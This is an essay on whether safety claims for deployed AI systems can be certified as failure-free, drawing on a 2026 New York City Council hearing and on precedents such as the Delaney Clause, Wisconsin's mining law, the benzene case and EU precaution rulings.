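# Whether safety claims for deployed AI systems can be certified as failure-free

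## What a promise that an AI system will never fail would have to say

Companies that offer AI systems to the public fit them with safeguards, meaning measures intended to stop a system from causing a given harm. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type into it, or monitor its use and cut off people who abuse it. These safeguards do fail, and legislators, courts and campaigners have begun to ask companies for written assurance that they will not. Certification goes further than a company's own assurance, because a body other than the maker signs a statement that the product meets a stated requirement. If the requirement is that an AI system never fails, whether anyone could honestly sign depends a good deal on exactly what the statement claims, and people who argue about it often have different statements in mind.

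### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI that ran for just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, by BetaNYC's count in *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed witnesses from four companies: Logan Graham of Anthropic, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. They testified under oath. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked them to "quantify the risk imposed by AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario" (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

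Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know how likely a catastrophe was. She said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable", and that developers should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best". Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports her conclusion that no company in the room could put a figure on the risk of something cataclysmic. Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026) also reports that the four could not say how big the risk is.

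Menin had asked for an estimate, which is weaker than a guarantee. But a company that cannot estimate a risk cannot truthfully guarantee that it is zero, so the lack of an estimate for catastrophic failures also rules out a guarantee against them.

Dwyer's reply had more substance than Menin allowed, although it is not quite consistent. If 1% is too high, OpenAI must have a ceiling below 1% in mind, and an "extremely strong case" must show that the risk is under it. The number then matters after all, at least as a limit. Dwyer also didn't say what period the risk covers. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year grows to about 40% over fifty years if the years are independent of one another, while a 1% chance over the whole future is a far smaller danger. She was speaking about loss of human control, and OpenAI appears to be more tolerant of lesser harms. Menin raised a remark by its chief executive,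 Sam Altman, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. Dugan reported that Dwyer answered that "some risks are unacceptable" but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. She did not say which bad things would be acceptable, or how many.

### Risk and proof

Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate (an elected watchdog over city government), gave the City Council a list of harms AI has already caused, including the harassment of women and girls with generated sexual images (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). This harassment is a better working example of failure than the end of the world, because it is easy to picture and has already happened many times.

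A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. An image generator that can make a sexual picture of a real woman is a hazard even if nobody asks it for one. The harm comes when someone makes the picture and passes it around. A filter that blocks such pictures is a safeguard, and the residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. Unless a developer builds a model that lacks this ability, the hazard remains and the developer works to reduce the residual risk. Graham seemed to accept this when he told the Council that companies must do "the science of mitigating the risks," since mitigating a risk reduces it but leaves some of it.

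In law, the burden of proof determines whether the company must provide evidence that its system is safe or the objector must provide evidence that it is not. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Campaigners mostly argue about the burden of proof, but the standard of proof can matter just as much. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the Council he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity will lose control of AI on the current path. If objectors carried the burden at the civil standard, he would have to prove that estimate before anyone could stop a company. Moving the burden to the company at the same standard would help less than it seems, because a model with a 49% chance of catastrophe is still more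 likely safe than not. Dwyer's formula puts the burden on the company and sets a much higher standard, but "extremely strong" has no settled legal meaning, and she didn't say who would judge whether a company had met it.

### One safeguard claim in four forms

Suppose an image generator has a filter that scores every finished picture for how likely it is to be a sexual image of a real person, and the company wants to reassure the public. The company could make at least four different statements.

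| Form of claim | Possible wording | If one such image reaches a user |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute claim | "Our generator cannot produce a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent." | The claim is false. |
| Bounded claim | "From January to June, with the filter on, fewer than one request in a million will produce such an image." | The claim may still be true. |
| Proof about a specification | "No picture reaches a user unless the filter has scored it below 0.2." | The claim is still true if the filter gave the picture a low score. |
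| Promise about conduct | "We test the filter every month and fix each failure within 48 hours of learning of it." | The claim is still true if the company tested on time and fixes the failure on time. |

Most people would like to have the absolute claim, and some products can support it. The maker of a pocket calculator could safely make it, because a calculator cannot draw anything. For a system that draws whatever users describe, "cannot" has to cover every request, every later version, and every copy from which someone has removed the filter. A request of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10<sup>400</sup> forms. Most of them are gibberish, but a filter has to handle those too. Testing can find failures among these requests but can never cover them all, so only a proof could establish the claim, and a single prohibited picture would refute it.

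A company may face legal exposure before that picture exists. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a factual claim to customers as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. A company that advertises that its system "cannot" fail because it has passed many tests is therefore open to challenge as soon as the ad runs. A witness who swears to a guarantee she does not believe also risks a perjury charge, which may partly explain why company witnesses talk the way they do under oath.

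A bounded claim replaces "never" with something that evidence can support: a rate, a set of conditions and a period. The evidence is a count of failures in a fair sample of real requests, made by someone who can recognise a failure. Refuting the claim takes more failures than the rate allows, so a single image is not enough unless the company has promised a rate of zero under narrow conditions and the image was produced within them. The difficulty is as much political as technical, because a company that publishes the claim is announcing in advance that there will be victims. At ten million requests a day, a service could produce nearly ten of these pictures daily, or some 1,800 in six months, without breaking the company's promise.

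The conditions attached to a promised failure rate also need careful reading. A rate that holds for ordinary users may be a poor guide to how often the filter fails against people who try to beat it, and those people do much of the harm. Evidence about them comes from adversarial testing, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make the filter fail. If the true rate exceeds the promised one, a customer may have a claim for breach of contract, but the company holds the logs, so many cases will depend on who has the burden of proof.

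Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or model meets a precisely written specification, supports a claim of the third form. In the example, the proof would concern the fairly small program that carries each picture from the generator to the filter and on to the user. Engineers can specify what that program must do and prove that it does so on every input. They would still need evidence that the company's servers run the same program and that the hardware behaves as they assumed in the proof. Nobody can do the same for the sentence the public cares about, because consent is a fact about a person's wishes, and no specification of the picture alone can capture it.

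The third claim is false only if a picture was released without a score or with a score of 0.2 or more. If the filter gave a picture of a real woman a score of 0.1, the theorem still holds but has not helped her. The company has not lied about its software. But it would have misled people if it had advertised the theorem as proof that the generator is safe, and a regulator could pursue it for that.

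Companies actually make promises about their conduct. Before the hearing, an OpenAI executive wrote to the Council that the company tests its models and will "monitor for failures of our safeguards", according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. Records of test dates, results, who ran the tests and what changed afterwards would support a claim like this. A skipped test would refute it, but a harmful image alone would not. The letter added that in practice this work "can mean pausing training to strengthen safeguards". Because "can" doesn't commit OpenAI to a pause in any particular circumstances, no event would show that the company had broken its word. The version in the table specifies a month and a period of 48 hours, so an auditor could check it.

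A false promise about conduct can count as deception, like any other false statement to customers. It also bears on negligence, where courts generally ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. One of the Council's bills takes a similar approach and would let people sue over foreseeable misuse of an AI system if the company had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Under such a rule, a company could owe nothing to someone harmed when a safeguard failed, because it had taken reasonable care. Friend said for Google that what is illegal without AI is "still illegal with AI", but that doesn't settle who pays in such a case. Menin pressed the witnesses on liability and, by Ya Libnan's account, grew frustrated when they didn't answer directly.

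### Who signs, and for whom

Any of the four sentences could appear in several kinds of document, and the kind of document determines who can act if the sentence turns out to be false.

A warranty is a seller's promise to a buyer about the product. If the promise is false, the buyer can claim money, usually without having to prove that the seller was careless. A warranty mainly protects customers, and the woman in the picture is usually not one. She needs her own right to sue, which is roughly what the Council's liability bill would give her.

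A written undertaking is a signed promise to a regulator or a court about what the company will do or prevent. Its strength is that the regulator or court can act on a breach without waiting for a customer to complain. Courts in some countries can also back their own orders with a penalty payment, a sum fixed in advance and owed for each breach or each day of non-compliance. A Dutch court did this in its judgment on xAI's chatbot Grok.

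In certification, an outside body signs the claim and risks its reputation along with the maker's. The Council is also considering a version of this. According to Shore News Network, the bill, which is not yet law, would bar anyone from marketing, selling or deploying certain AI models in the city unless a third party has validated them and a human operator can shut them down. Violations could cost up to $25,000 per instance. The validation would cover performance, privacy, disparate impact (whether a system treats some groups worse than others) and safety. Safety would need a more specific definition before anyone could sign. An outside body could attest that a company tests its filter every month, or that the shutdown control worked in a trial, but it could not honestly attest that the filter never fails, for the same reasons that the company could not.

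A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike the other three documents, it is not itself a promise. If a reader finds a weak step in the argument, the company has to repair the argument or withdraw the system, but it owes money only where a law or contract requires it. Dwyer's "extremely strong case" probably comes closest to this, though a safety case needs a reader with the power to reject it.

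### Four positions

People hold four different views about what the law should require. Some would make a company show that its system does no harm before releasing it, and Williams leaned this way when he asked the city to limit exposure to AI "until it has been shown to be safe". Others answer that no useful technology could pass such a test, and that the law should set a limit on residual risk and make the company show that its system stays below it. Supporters of formal verification want mathematical proof for every part of the system that can be precisely specified, so that at least those parts carry a guarantee. Still others would require no promise about failure but would make the company pay when a safeguard fails, reasoning that it would then learn how much to spend on safety.

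## The view that proof of no harm must come first

People who want to bar unproven AI systems often start with who holds the evidence. The developer runs the tests, sees the failures, decides which results to publish and collects the revenue, while everyone else has little of the data and may suffer much of the harm. If the law lets a company sell a product until somebody proves it dangerous, that person needs evidence that is mostly on the company's servers. The company also has a reason not to look too hard for failures, since nobody can use an undiscovered failure against it. Requiring evidence before sale gives the company a reason to collect it.

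Some harms also can't be undone. *The Minnesota Prove It First Bill and the Myth of Sulfide Ore* (Emerman, 2023), a report for a campaign group that opposes new copper mines, gives an example from mining. Sulfide ore contains metals combined with sulfur. Miners crush the rock and leave the waste above ground, where air and water turn the sulfides into sulfuric acid. The acid dissolves heavy metals and carries them into streams, and this can go on long after the company has sold the copper. Emerman reports that maintenance at one closed gold mine in California may have to continue forever. Fining a company doesn't remove the pollution, and the leak of an AI model or the wide sharing of a sexual image is about as hard to undo. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

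While nobody knows whether a product is harmful, either the company has to wait or the public is exposed to the risk. Defenders of new technology sometimes reply that society accepts such risks. Emerman counters this by quoting Hopkins and Kemp, who studied safety standards for mine waste. They argue that "society" is not an entity that can accept anything, and that who bears a risk depends on a contest between unequal political forces.

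These are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company, but they bear less on how strong that proof must be. Irreversible harm justifies demanding very strong evidence, but demanding proof that no harm will occur requires a further argument. American lawmakers took the step from strong evidence to proof for food in 1958, and Wisconsin's legislature took a similar one for mines forty years later.

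### The Delaney Clause

A single sentence of the federal law on food additives, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), contains both kinds of rule. Under the first half, the government may not approve an additive if the data fail to establish that the proposed use is safe. This puts the burden on the company and leaves officials to judge what is safe enough. The second half, known as the Delaney Clause, provides that no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals, so officials have no discretion once they have made that finding.

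Delaney wanted the clause because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved food containing small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. He said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that they had no way to determine a safe level for such substances. Congress put an almost identical clause into its 1960 law on colour additives, after Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, testified that nobody could say "with any assurance at all" what a safe dose would be. He argued that officials who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one should not have discretion to permit any. He added that if science later provided a basis for setting limits, his department would ask Congress for the power to set them.

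The clause is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers only cancer, and applies only after a test has found that hazard. For every other danger, the FDA can weigh how much people will consume and how strong the effect is. But where the clause applies, the FDA cannot consider how small the remaining risk is.

The FDA tried to change this in 1986. Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two dyes for lipstick, face powder and other cosmetics, had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The agency called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and approved both dyes. It also claimed the power to disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in court.

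In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that the risks were trivial. One estimate before the court put the lifetime risk from eating a peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days at one in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye. The judges still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had required the agency to refuse approval for any dye it found to cause cancer in animals. They knew that courts had read other safety laws as allowing some risk, as the Supreme Court did in its 1980 judgment on benzene in workplaces, but they concluded that this law could not be read that way.

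The two figures deserve some caution. Nobody can observe a risk of one in 19 billion, because that is more people than have ever been alive at once. The scientists calculated it from animal tests and estimates of exposure, and the judges noted that such calculations rely on assumptions to fill gaps. The figures also describe the risk to one user. If all 240 million or so Americans of the time had used the red dye at the worst-case level, it would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. The orange dye would probably have caused none. "Trivial" fits the orange dye better than the red one, but the clause did not let the FDA treat them differently.

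The judges suggested why Congress might have wanted such a rigid rule. Legislators were alarmed about cancer. They also thought colours were nearly worthless (Delaney said they had no value except "eye appeal"), so a ban that went too far would do little harm. And Congress could amend the law if it turned out to be a mistake.

*Les v. Reilly* applied the same reasoning to products that farmers valued more, the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. Their residues could become more concentrated when manufacturers processed crops into foods such as raisins or flour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found that all four caused cancer but judged the risk negligible and kept its approvals in place. The Ninth Circuit set the decision aside, holding that Congress had meant to bar additives that cause cancer "regardless of the degree of risk involved". It left the EPA's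 complaint that this was bad policy to Congress.

The policy did have odd results. The clause applied to processed food, while a more lenient rule applied to raw crops, so a farmer might be allowed to use a pesticide on tomatoes sold fresh but not on tomatoes sold for canning. After the Supreme Court left the ruling in place, EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, a former head of the agency, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

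In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and created a single standard for raw and processed food. Under this standard, the EPA may permit a residue only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to it. The standard still refers to no harm, but officials no longer need to be completely certain of it. In practice, the EPA has usually accepted a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million, so the claim is bounded even though its wording sounds absolute. The FDA has long defined a safe food additive in nearly the same terms, and it acknowledges in its regulation that nobody can establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty.

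The 1996 law was only partly a retreat. It kept the burden of proof on the company and applied the new standard to raw food, which the Delaney Clause had not covered. Congress also told the EPA to take special account of infants and children. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out that, "contrary to widespread reports", the Act did not repeal the Delaney Clause, and other food additives remained subject to it.

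Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and medicines, is a recent example of how the Delaney Clause works. As Shaheen recounts in a law review article, the FDA banned it from cosmetics in 1990 but still allowed it in food and oral medicines. Campaigners cited the clause when they petitioned for a full ban in 2022. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval and gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply. The agency said that the dye caused cancer in male rats by a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, but the clause required a ban anyway. Although the clause left officials no discretion over the outcome, they evidently had a good deal over the timing, since 35 years passed between the cosmetics ban and the FDA's decision on food and medicines.

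### Wisconsin's example mines

Wisconsin's legislators asked a mining company to find another mine that had not polluted. They did not ask it to prove that its own future mine would never pollute, which no company could have done. The Assembly passed the bill by 91 votes to 6, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported it.

*1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (Wisconsin Legislature, 1998) barred the state from permitting a sulfide mine until officials had verified that a mine in acid-generating rock in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without polluting water through acid drainage or heavy metals. They also had to verify that such a mine had been closed for at least ten years without causing such pollution. The test after closure matters because acid can take years to appear.

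The Act defined "pollution" as damage that led to a violation of environmental law, as established in a legal proceeding or a settlement. A mine under lax regulators could therefore have a cleaner record than a less damaging mine under strict ones. The legislators partly addressed this problem by also requiring monitoring data that showed no significant pollution, and by excluding mines whose owners had gone out of business without leaving anyone liable.

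The main attempt to meet the test came from Nicolet Minerals, which wanted to mine zinc and copper near Crandon in northern Wisconsin. According to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171*, the company put forward three other mines as examples in January 1999. It offered McLaughlin, a gold mine in California, for the operating test; Cullaton Lake, a disused gold mine in northern Canada, for the closure test; and Sacaton, a copper mine in the Arizona desert that had run from 1972 to 1984, for both.

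Opponents petitioned for rules requiring that a single mine pass both tests and that the example resemble the proposed site. The state's Natural Resources Board unanimously refused in December 1999. The department's lawyers read the Act as allowing a different mine for each test. The department's staff had suggested an amendment requiring "similar geologic characteristics", but the legislature had repeatedly voted such amendments down. The Act was very strict about the example's record, but it let a company offer a desert mine as evidence about a site surrounded by lakes and wetlands.

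Officials visited all three mines and met regulators in Arizona, California and Canada. In May 2002 the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources told the company that Sacaton did not qualify. The department had found no reason to think the mine had polluted anything, but there was "simply not enough information" about what had happened after closure. Because the company had the burden of proof, missing data counted against it.

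The department never reached a final decision on the whole set. Nicolet's owners sold the company, and in October 2003 two tribes that had opposed the mine bought it. Two days later Nicolet withdrew its application, writing that it was "doubtful" that the company could "in good faith, meet its burden of proof" (quoted in ZNetwork's *Crandon Mine Update, Wisconsin*). The letter is weak evidence of what the industry believed, because its writers answered to the mine's opponents by then, though campaigners like to cite it. Emerman writes that eight candidate mines came up over the law's lifetime and that all were discredited, but the department's account records a ruling on only one.

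The best-known candidate was Wisconsin's own Flambeau copper mine. Senator Tom Tiffany, who sponsored the repeal, argued that it proved sulfide mining could be safe, according to WNMU-FM's *Legislator wants to lift Wisconsin mining moratorium* (2017). Flambeau had operated for only four years, so it could not have passed the ten-year operating test. Its record after closure is also disputed. A federal judge found that it had discharged a minimal amount of copper, and an appeals court reversed the ruling. Emerman reports copper levels so high in a stream crossing the site that almost nothing lives in it. The legislature repealed the law in 2017, effective July 2018.

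Campaigners in Minnesota have tried to pass a tighter version for several years. The current bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 954* (2025), went to a House committee in February 2025. As of late February 2026, the only later entries in the official record were new co-authors.

| | Wisconsin's law, 1998–2018 | Minnesota's bill, HF 954 |
|---|---|---|
| Example required | Ten clean years in operation and ten after closure; two different mines would do | One mine that passes both tests |
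| Location | United States or Canada | United States, with similar climate and distance to water |
| What disqualifies an example | A legally established violation, or significant pollution in the monitoring data | Any release of a hazardous substance, pollutant or contaminant |
| What officials may not do until then | Issue the mining permit | Issue permits or carry out an environmental review |

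Minnesota's sponsors fixed the weakness about relevance but made the test much harder to pass. Emerman, who supports the bill, checked nine candidate mines and found that none would qualify even if it had never polluted, because each was in the wrong country, still open, too short-lived or in the wrong climate. The ban on environmental reviews seems a mistake even on the campaigners' own terms, since a review is how the state would learn what a particular mine might do.

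### What campaigners ask of AI companies

Proposals to bar AI systems until they are shown to be safe set very different standards of proof. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first condition requires strong evidence, as measured by agreement among experts, but scientists can broadly agree that something is safe without claiming that it can never fail. The second requires public consent, which safety evidence alone would not satisfy.

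Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require "adequate safety measures", a much lower standard than absolute safety.

The campaign group ControlAI sets different standards of proof in different parts of its plan. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to have a licence to train models above a set amount of computing power. It would ban any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. A developer could not avoid the ban by offering evidence of safety, much as a dye maker cannot avoid the Delaney Clause by showing that the risk is small. For other systems with dangerous capabilities, developers would need a safety case, which ControlAI describes as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". Robust arguments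 are strong evidence, but ControlAI also says in the plan that AI systems "must not be able to escape their designated environments", and a developer who had to certify that sentence as written would be making an absolute claim.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to consistently asking for a claim of absolute safety. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that nobody has proved that people can control superintelligence, and that nobody should build it without such a proof. He doubts the proof is possible, and has compared a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine. His condition therefore amounts to a permanent ban, as he says fairly openly. Some others who want a halt think it is wrong to demand a literal proof.

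Only Yampolskiy's position and parts of ControlAI's plan depend on a standard that no evidence could meet. The Statement on Superintelligence does not, so pointing out that nothing is perfectly safe does not rebut it. Its supporters still need to explain how much agreement counts as a consensus, because a developer could claim one too early and a few determined sceptics could deny one forever.

### Bans, lost benefits and better tests

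The most common objection is that a rule requiring proof of no harm is effectively a ban. Wisconsin's law largely worked as one. The Sierra Club called it "simply a permit condition", but Clean Wisconsin, another supporter, celebrates it in *Mining Moratorium Act* as a law that "essentially put an end to" many types of metal mining. Emerman calls Minnesota's bill "essentially a 20-year moratorium". He calculates that a suitable mine would have to run cleanly from 2023 to 2033 and then stay clean until 2043. Companies also had to risk the expense of applying, because Wisconsin's officials would rule on the examples only at the end of the permit process. Critics complained that companies had no guarantee that any example would qualify (Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, 2021).

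Supporters can reply that a condition isn't unfair just because nobody meets it. If no sulfide mine has ever stayed clean for twenty years, that is a fact about mining that people living downstream would like to know. The law was also not the only obstacle. Wisconsin Public Radio reported after the repeal that state regulators had approved just one mine for metals other than iron in more than four decades. Eight years after the repeal took effect, no company is mining any of the Wisconsin deposits listed in the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Recent and Potential Metallic Mining Projects in Wisconsin*. This suggests that the law's critics exaggerated, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect, because mines take a long time to plan.

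Food colouring survived the Delaney Clause because manufacturers could use other dyes. But an absolute rule acts as a ban when every version of a product carries the hazard. This is probably true of general-purpose AI, because a model that can write any program can write a harmful one, and a developer can't swap in an equally useful model without the hazard. A narrow system, such as one that only reads X-rays, might well pass a strict test for many of the harms people worry about.

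Wisconsin's method also works only if other places don't use it. If every state and province had passed the same law, no mine could ever have opened to prove itself. A city or a small country could apply this approach to AI, but a worldwide rule would have to allow limited trials somewhere, and an AI system that escaped from its trial would not stay in the place that had agreed to host it. Ten-year records also suit AI poorly, since companies replace their models every year or two. A regulator could count the record of earlier models instead, but a new model may behave quite differently. Tiffany made the same complaint about mines in *How Wisconsin can help America make things again*, calling the record of one in another state "irrelevant".

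A second objection is that people lose benefits while they wait. Tiffany pointed to the jobs that mining supports in neighbouring Minnesota. The judges in the 1987 case raised the more troubling possibility that a strict rule can make people less safe. A cosmetics maker barred from using a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million may switch to a dye that is poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million, because the absolute rule covers only cancer. An AI system would likewise need to be compared with whatever people use instead. If a hospital's doctors miss two tumours in a hundred, a rule that stops the hospital from using a model that misses one will lead to more deaths.

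Supporters reply that waiting can sacrifice less than it seems to. The Crandon ore, an estimated 55 million tons, is still in the ground and someone could mine it later with better methods, whereas a poisoned aquifer might never recover. This argument is strong for superintelligence, where everything could be lost and the benefits will probably still be available in twenty years, but weak for the hospital, whose patients can't wait that long. Supporters who rely on it should therefore apply the bar to only some AI systems, as the 2025 statement does.

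Congress was supposed to amend the law if it proved too strict, but it acted slowly. It took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, including four years after the Ninth Circuit told the EPA to take its complaint to Congress.

The objection about detection is, to my mind at least as serious as the other two, although it gets less attention.

The Delaney Clause sets no minimum amount, so its reach grew as chemists learned to find smaller traces and toxicologists tested more substances. The cosmetics industry told the court in 1987 that scientists had known of four human carcinogens in 1958 and of 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals, though food had not become more dangerous in those twenty years. A separate exception for animal feed permits some cancer-causing additives if an approved test finds "no residue" in the meat, so what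 counts as zero depends on the test. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* advised that the FDA may prohibit such an additive if no method can "reliably measure and confirm" whether residue is present.

An AI company under an absolute rule would face the same effect and a worse incentive. Each improvement in adversarial testing would uncover failures in systems that had passed the year before, and the company that tested hardest would have the most to report. Supporters can answer that the failures were there all along and it is better to know about them. They can also point to Sacaton, where officials treated a thin record as a reason to say no. Legislators could do the same for AI by requiring a minimum amount of independent testing, so that companies gained nothing by avoiding tests. But a company would then have to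 search thoroughly and find nothing, and few general-purpose systems, if any, could pass.

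## The view that the law should ask for acceptable risk

A regulator who accepts some risk avoids punishing the companies that test most thoroughly, because finding one failure does not necessarily mean that a company has broken a rule. But somebody has to set the limit, and somebody has to show whether a product is within it. American and European judges have worked on both problems for decades, and they have been far clearer that the limit is above zero than about where it is.

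### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene, an industrial solvent also found in petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had good evidence of leukaemia among workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million, but very little evidence about workers who had breathed less. Like Flemming with food dyes, it thought nobody could identify a safe dose, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

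In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the new limit. An appeals court had already struck it down, holding, in words the Supreme Court quoted, that Congress had not given OSHA "unbridled discretion to adopt standards designed to create absolutely risk-free workplaces". The five justices wrote four separate opinions, and *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, an early commentary, called the result "lengthy and confusing". Later courts have followed the plurality opinion, which had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the court.

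In the 1980 Benzene case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk. People drive cars and breathe city air, and few would call either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find a "significant risk" before it could set a limit. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act.

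The two figures are a factor of a million apart, and Stevens left the agency to judge the risks between them, adding that the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket". The red dye in the Delaney litigation, with a risk of one in nine million, would have fallen within that range.

Stevens also did not mention that one example gives the risk of a single drink and the other the risk of a habit. At one in a billion per glass, somebody who drank eight glasses a day for seventy years would face a lifetime risk of about one in 5,000, much closer to the dangerous example than to the harmless one. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, as the image filter's one-in-a-million rate showed.

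The plurality held that OSHA had the burden of showing that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the agency had failed to do so, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. The plurality did, however, let OSHA rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Marshall, dissenting in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* for four justices, accused his colleagues of ignoring the statute's plain meaning and objected that workers would now bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

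He had a point. The old limit stayed in force until 1987, when OSHA brought back the limit of 1 part per million, this time with the risk estimate the court had wanted. The agency calculated that 45 years of work at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, nearly a hundred times the risk Stevens had used as an example of a significant one. Few people worked at the full limit for that long, so the actual number of deaths was much smaller than that rate implies. Still, workers had faced the risk while the agency lacked the evidence to prove it.

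### "Adequate protection" from nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", and a separate provision lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) go further to reduce danger. In 1985 the NRC rewrote its rule on backfitting, which means ordering changes to plants it has already licensed. Under the new rule, the benefits of a change had to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued to the D.C. Circuit that the NRC could never consider cost.

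The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) was a partial win for the campaigners. The court held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, and it threw out the rule because it was unclear on this point. The NRC may consider cost when deciding whether to require more than adequate protection. The court also said that adequate protection "need not, and almost certainly will not, be the level of 'zero risk.'" In 1988 the NRC issued an amended rule that excluded cost from decisions about adequate protection, and the court upheld it the following year.

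A company that wants a licence must satisfy the NRC that its plant will give adequate protection. If the NRC later wants a licensed plant to do better than that, the burden of proof shifts to its own staff, who must show that the change would substantially increase safety and be worth the money.

Of the American models, this one is probably the most useful for AI because it separates two decisions that people tend to treat as one. Every company must meet a minimum level of safety, whatever the cost, and regulators can negotiate over anything beyond that. An obvious weakness is that the NRC never put a number on the minimum. When the campaigners went back to court over this, the judges let the NRC keep deciding case by case.

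### Precaution and practicability in Europe

European law has a reputation for being stricter, largely because the precautionary principle lets officials act against a danger before scientists have fully established it. Pfizer tested the limits of the principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), which the EU's lower court decided in 2002.

Farmers had been feeding animals small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer made, to speed up their growth. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that related human medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed evidence from Denmark and found no immediate risk to public health there. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, banned this use of the drug anyway in 1998.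 Pfizer argued that the Council was in effect demanding zero risk.

The judges agreed with Pfizer that the Council could not demand proof of zero risk. They wrote that "a 'zero risk' does not exist", because nobody can prove scientifically that an antibiotic in animal feed carries no present or future danger. But officials could not base a ban on conjecture either. They had to show that they had assessed the science as thoroughly as they could, and that it gave them enough reason to conclude there was a risk. They did not have to prove that the harm was real or wait until people fell ill. Once they had met this standard, Pfizer could win only by showing a manifest error. It failed to do so, and the court upheld the ban.

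The court rejected a zero-risk standard, but the company still lost its product. The regulator carried the same burden as in the benzene case but needed much less evidence to meet it. An AI developer facing a similar ban could not defeat it by pointing out that scientists disagree.

Five years later the European Commission came close to arguing for an absolute duty. An EU directive of 1989 makes employers responsible for ensuring the safety and health of workers "in every aspect related to the work". Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires this only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the Commission argued that these words let employers escape that responsibility. It read the directive as making employers responsible for any harm to workers except in the few cases the directive listed, such as exceptional events that no amount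 of care could have prevented.

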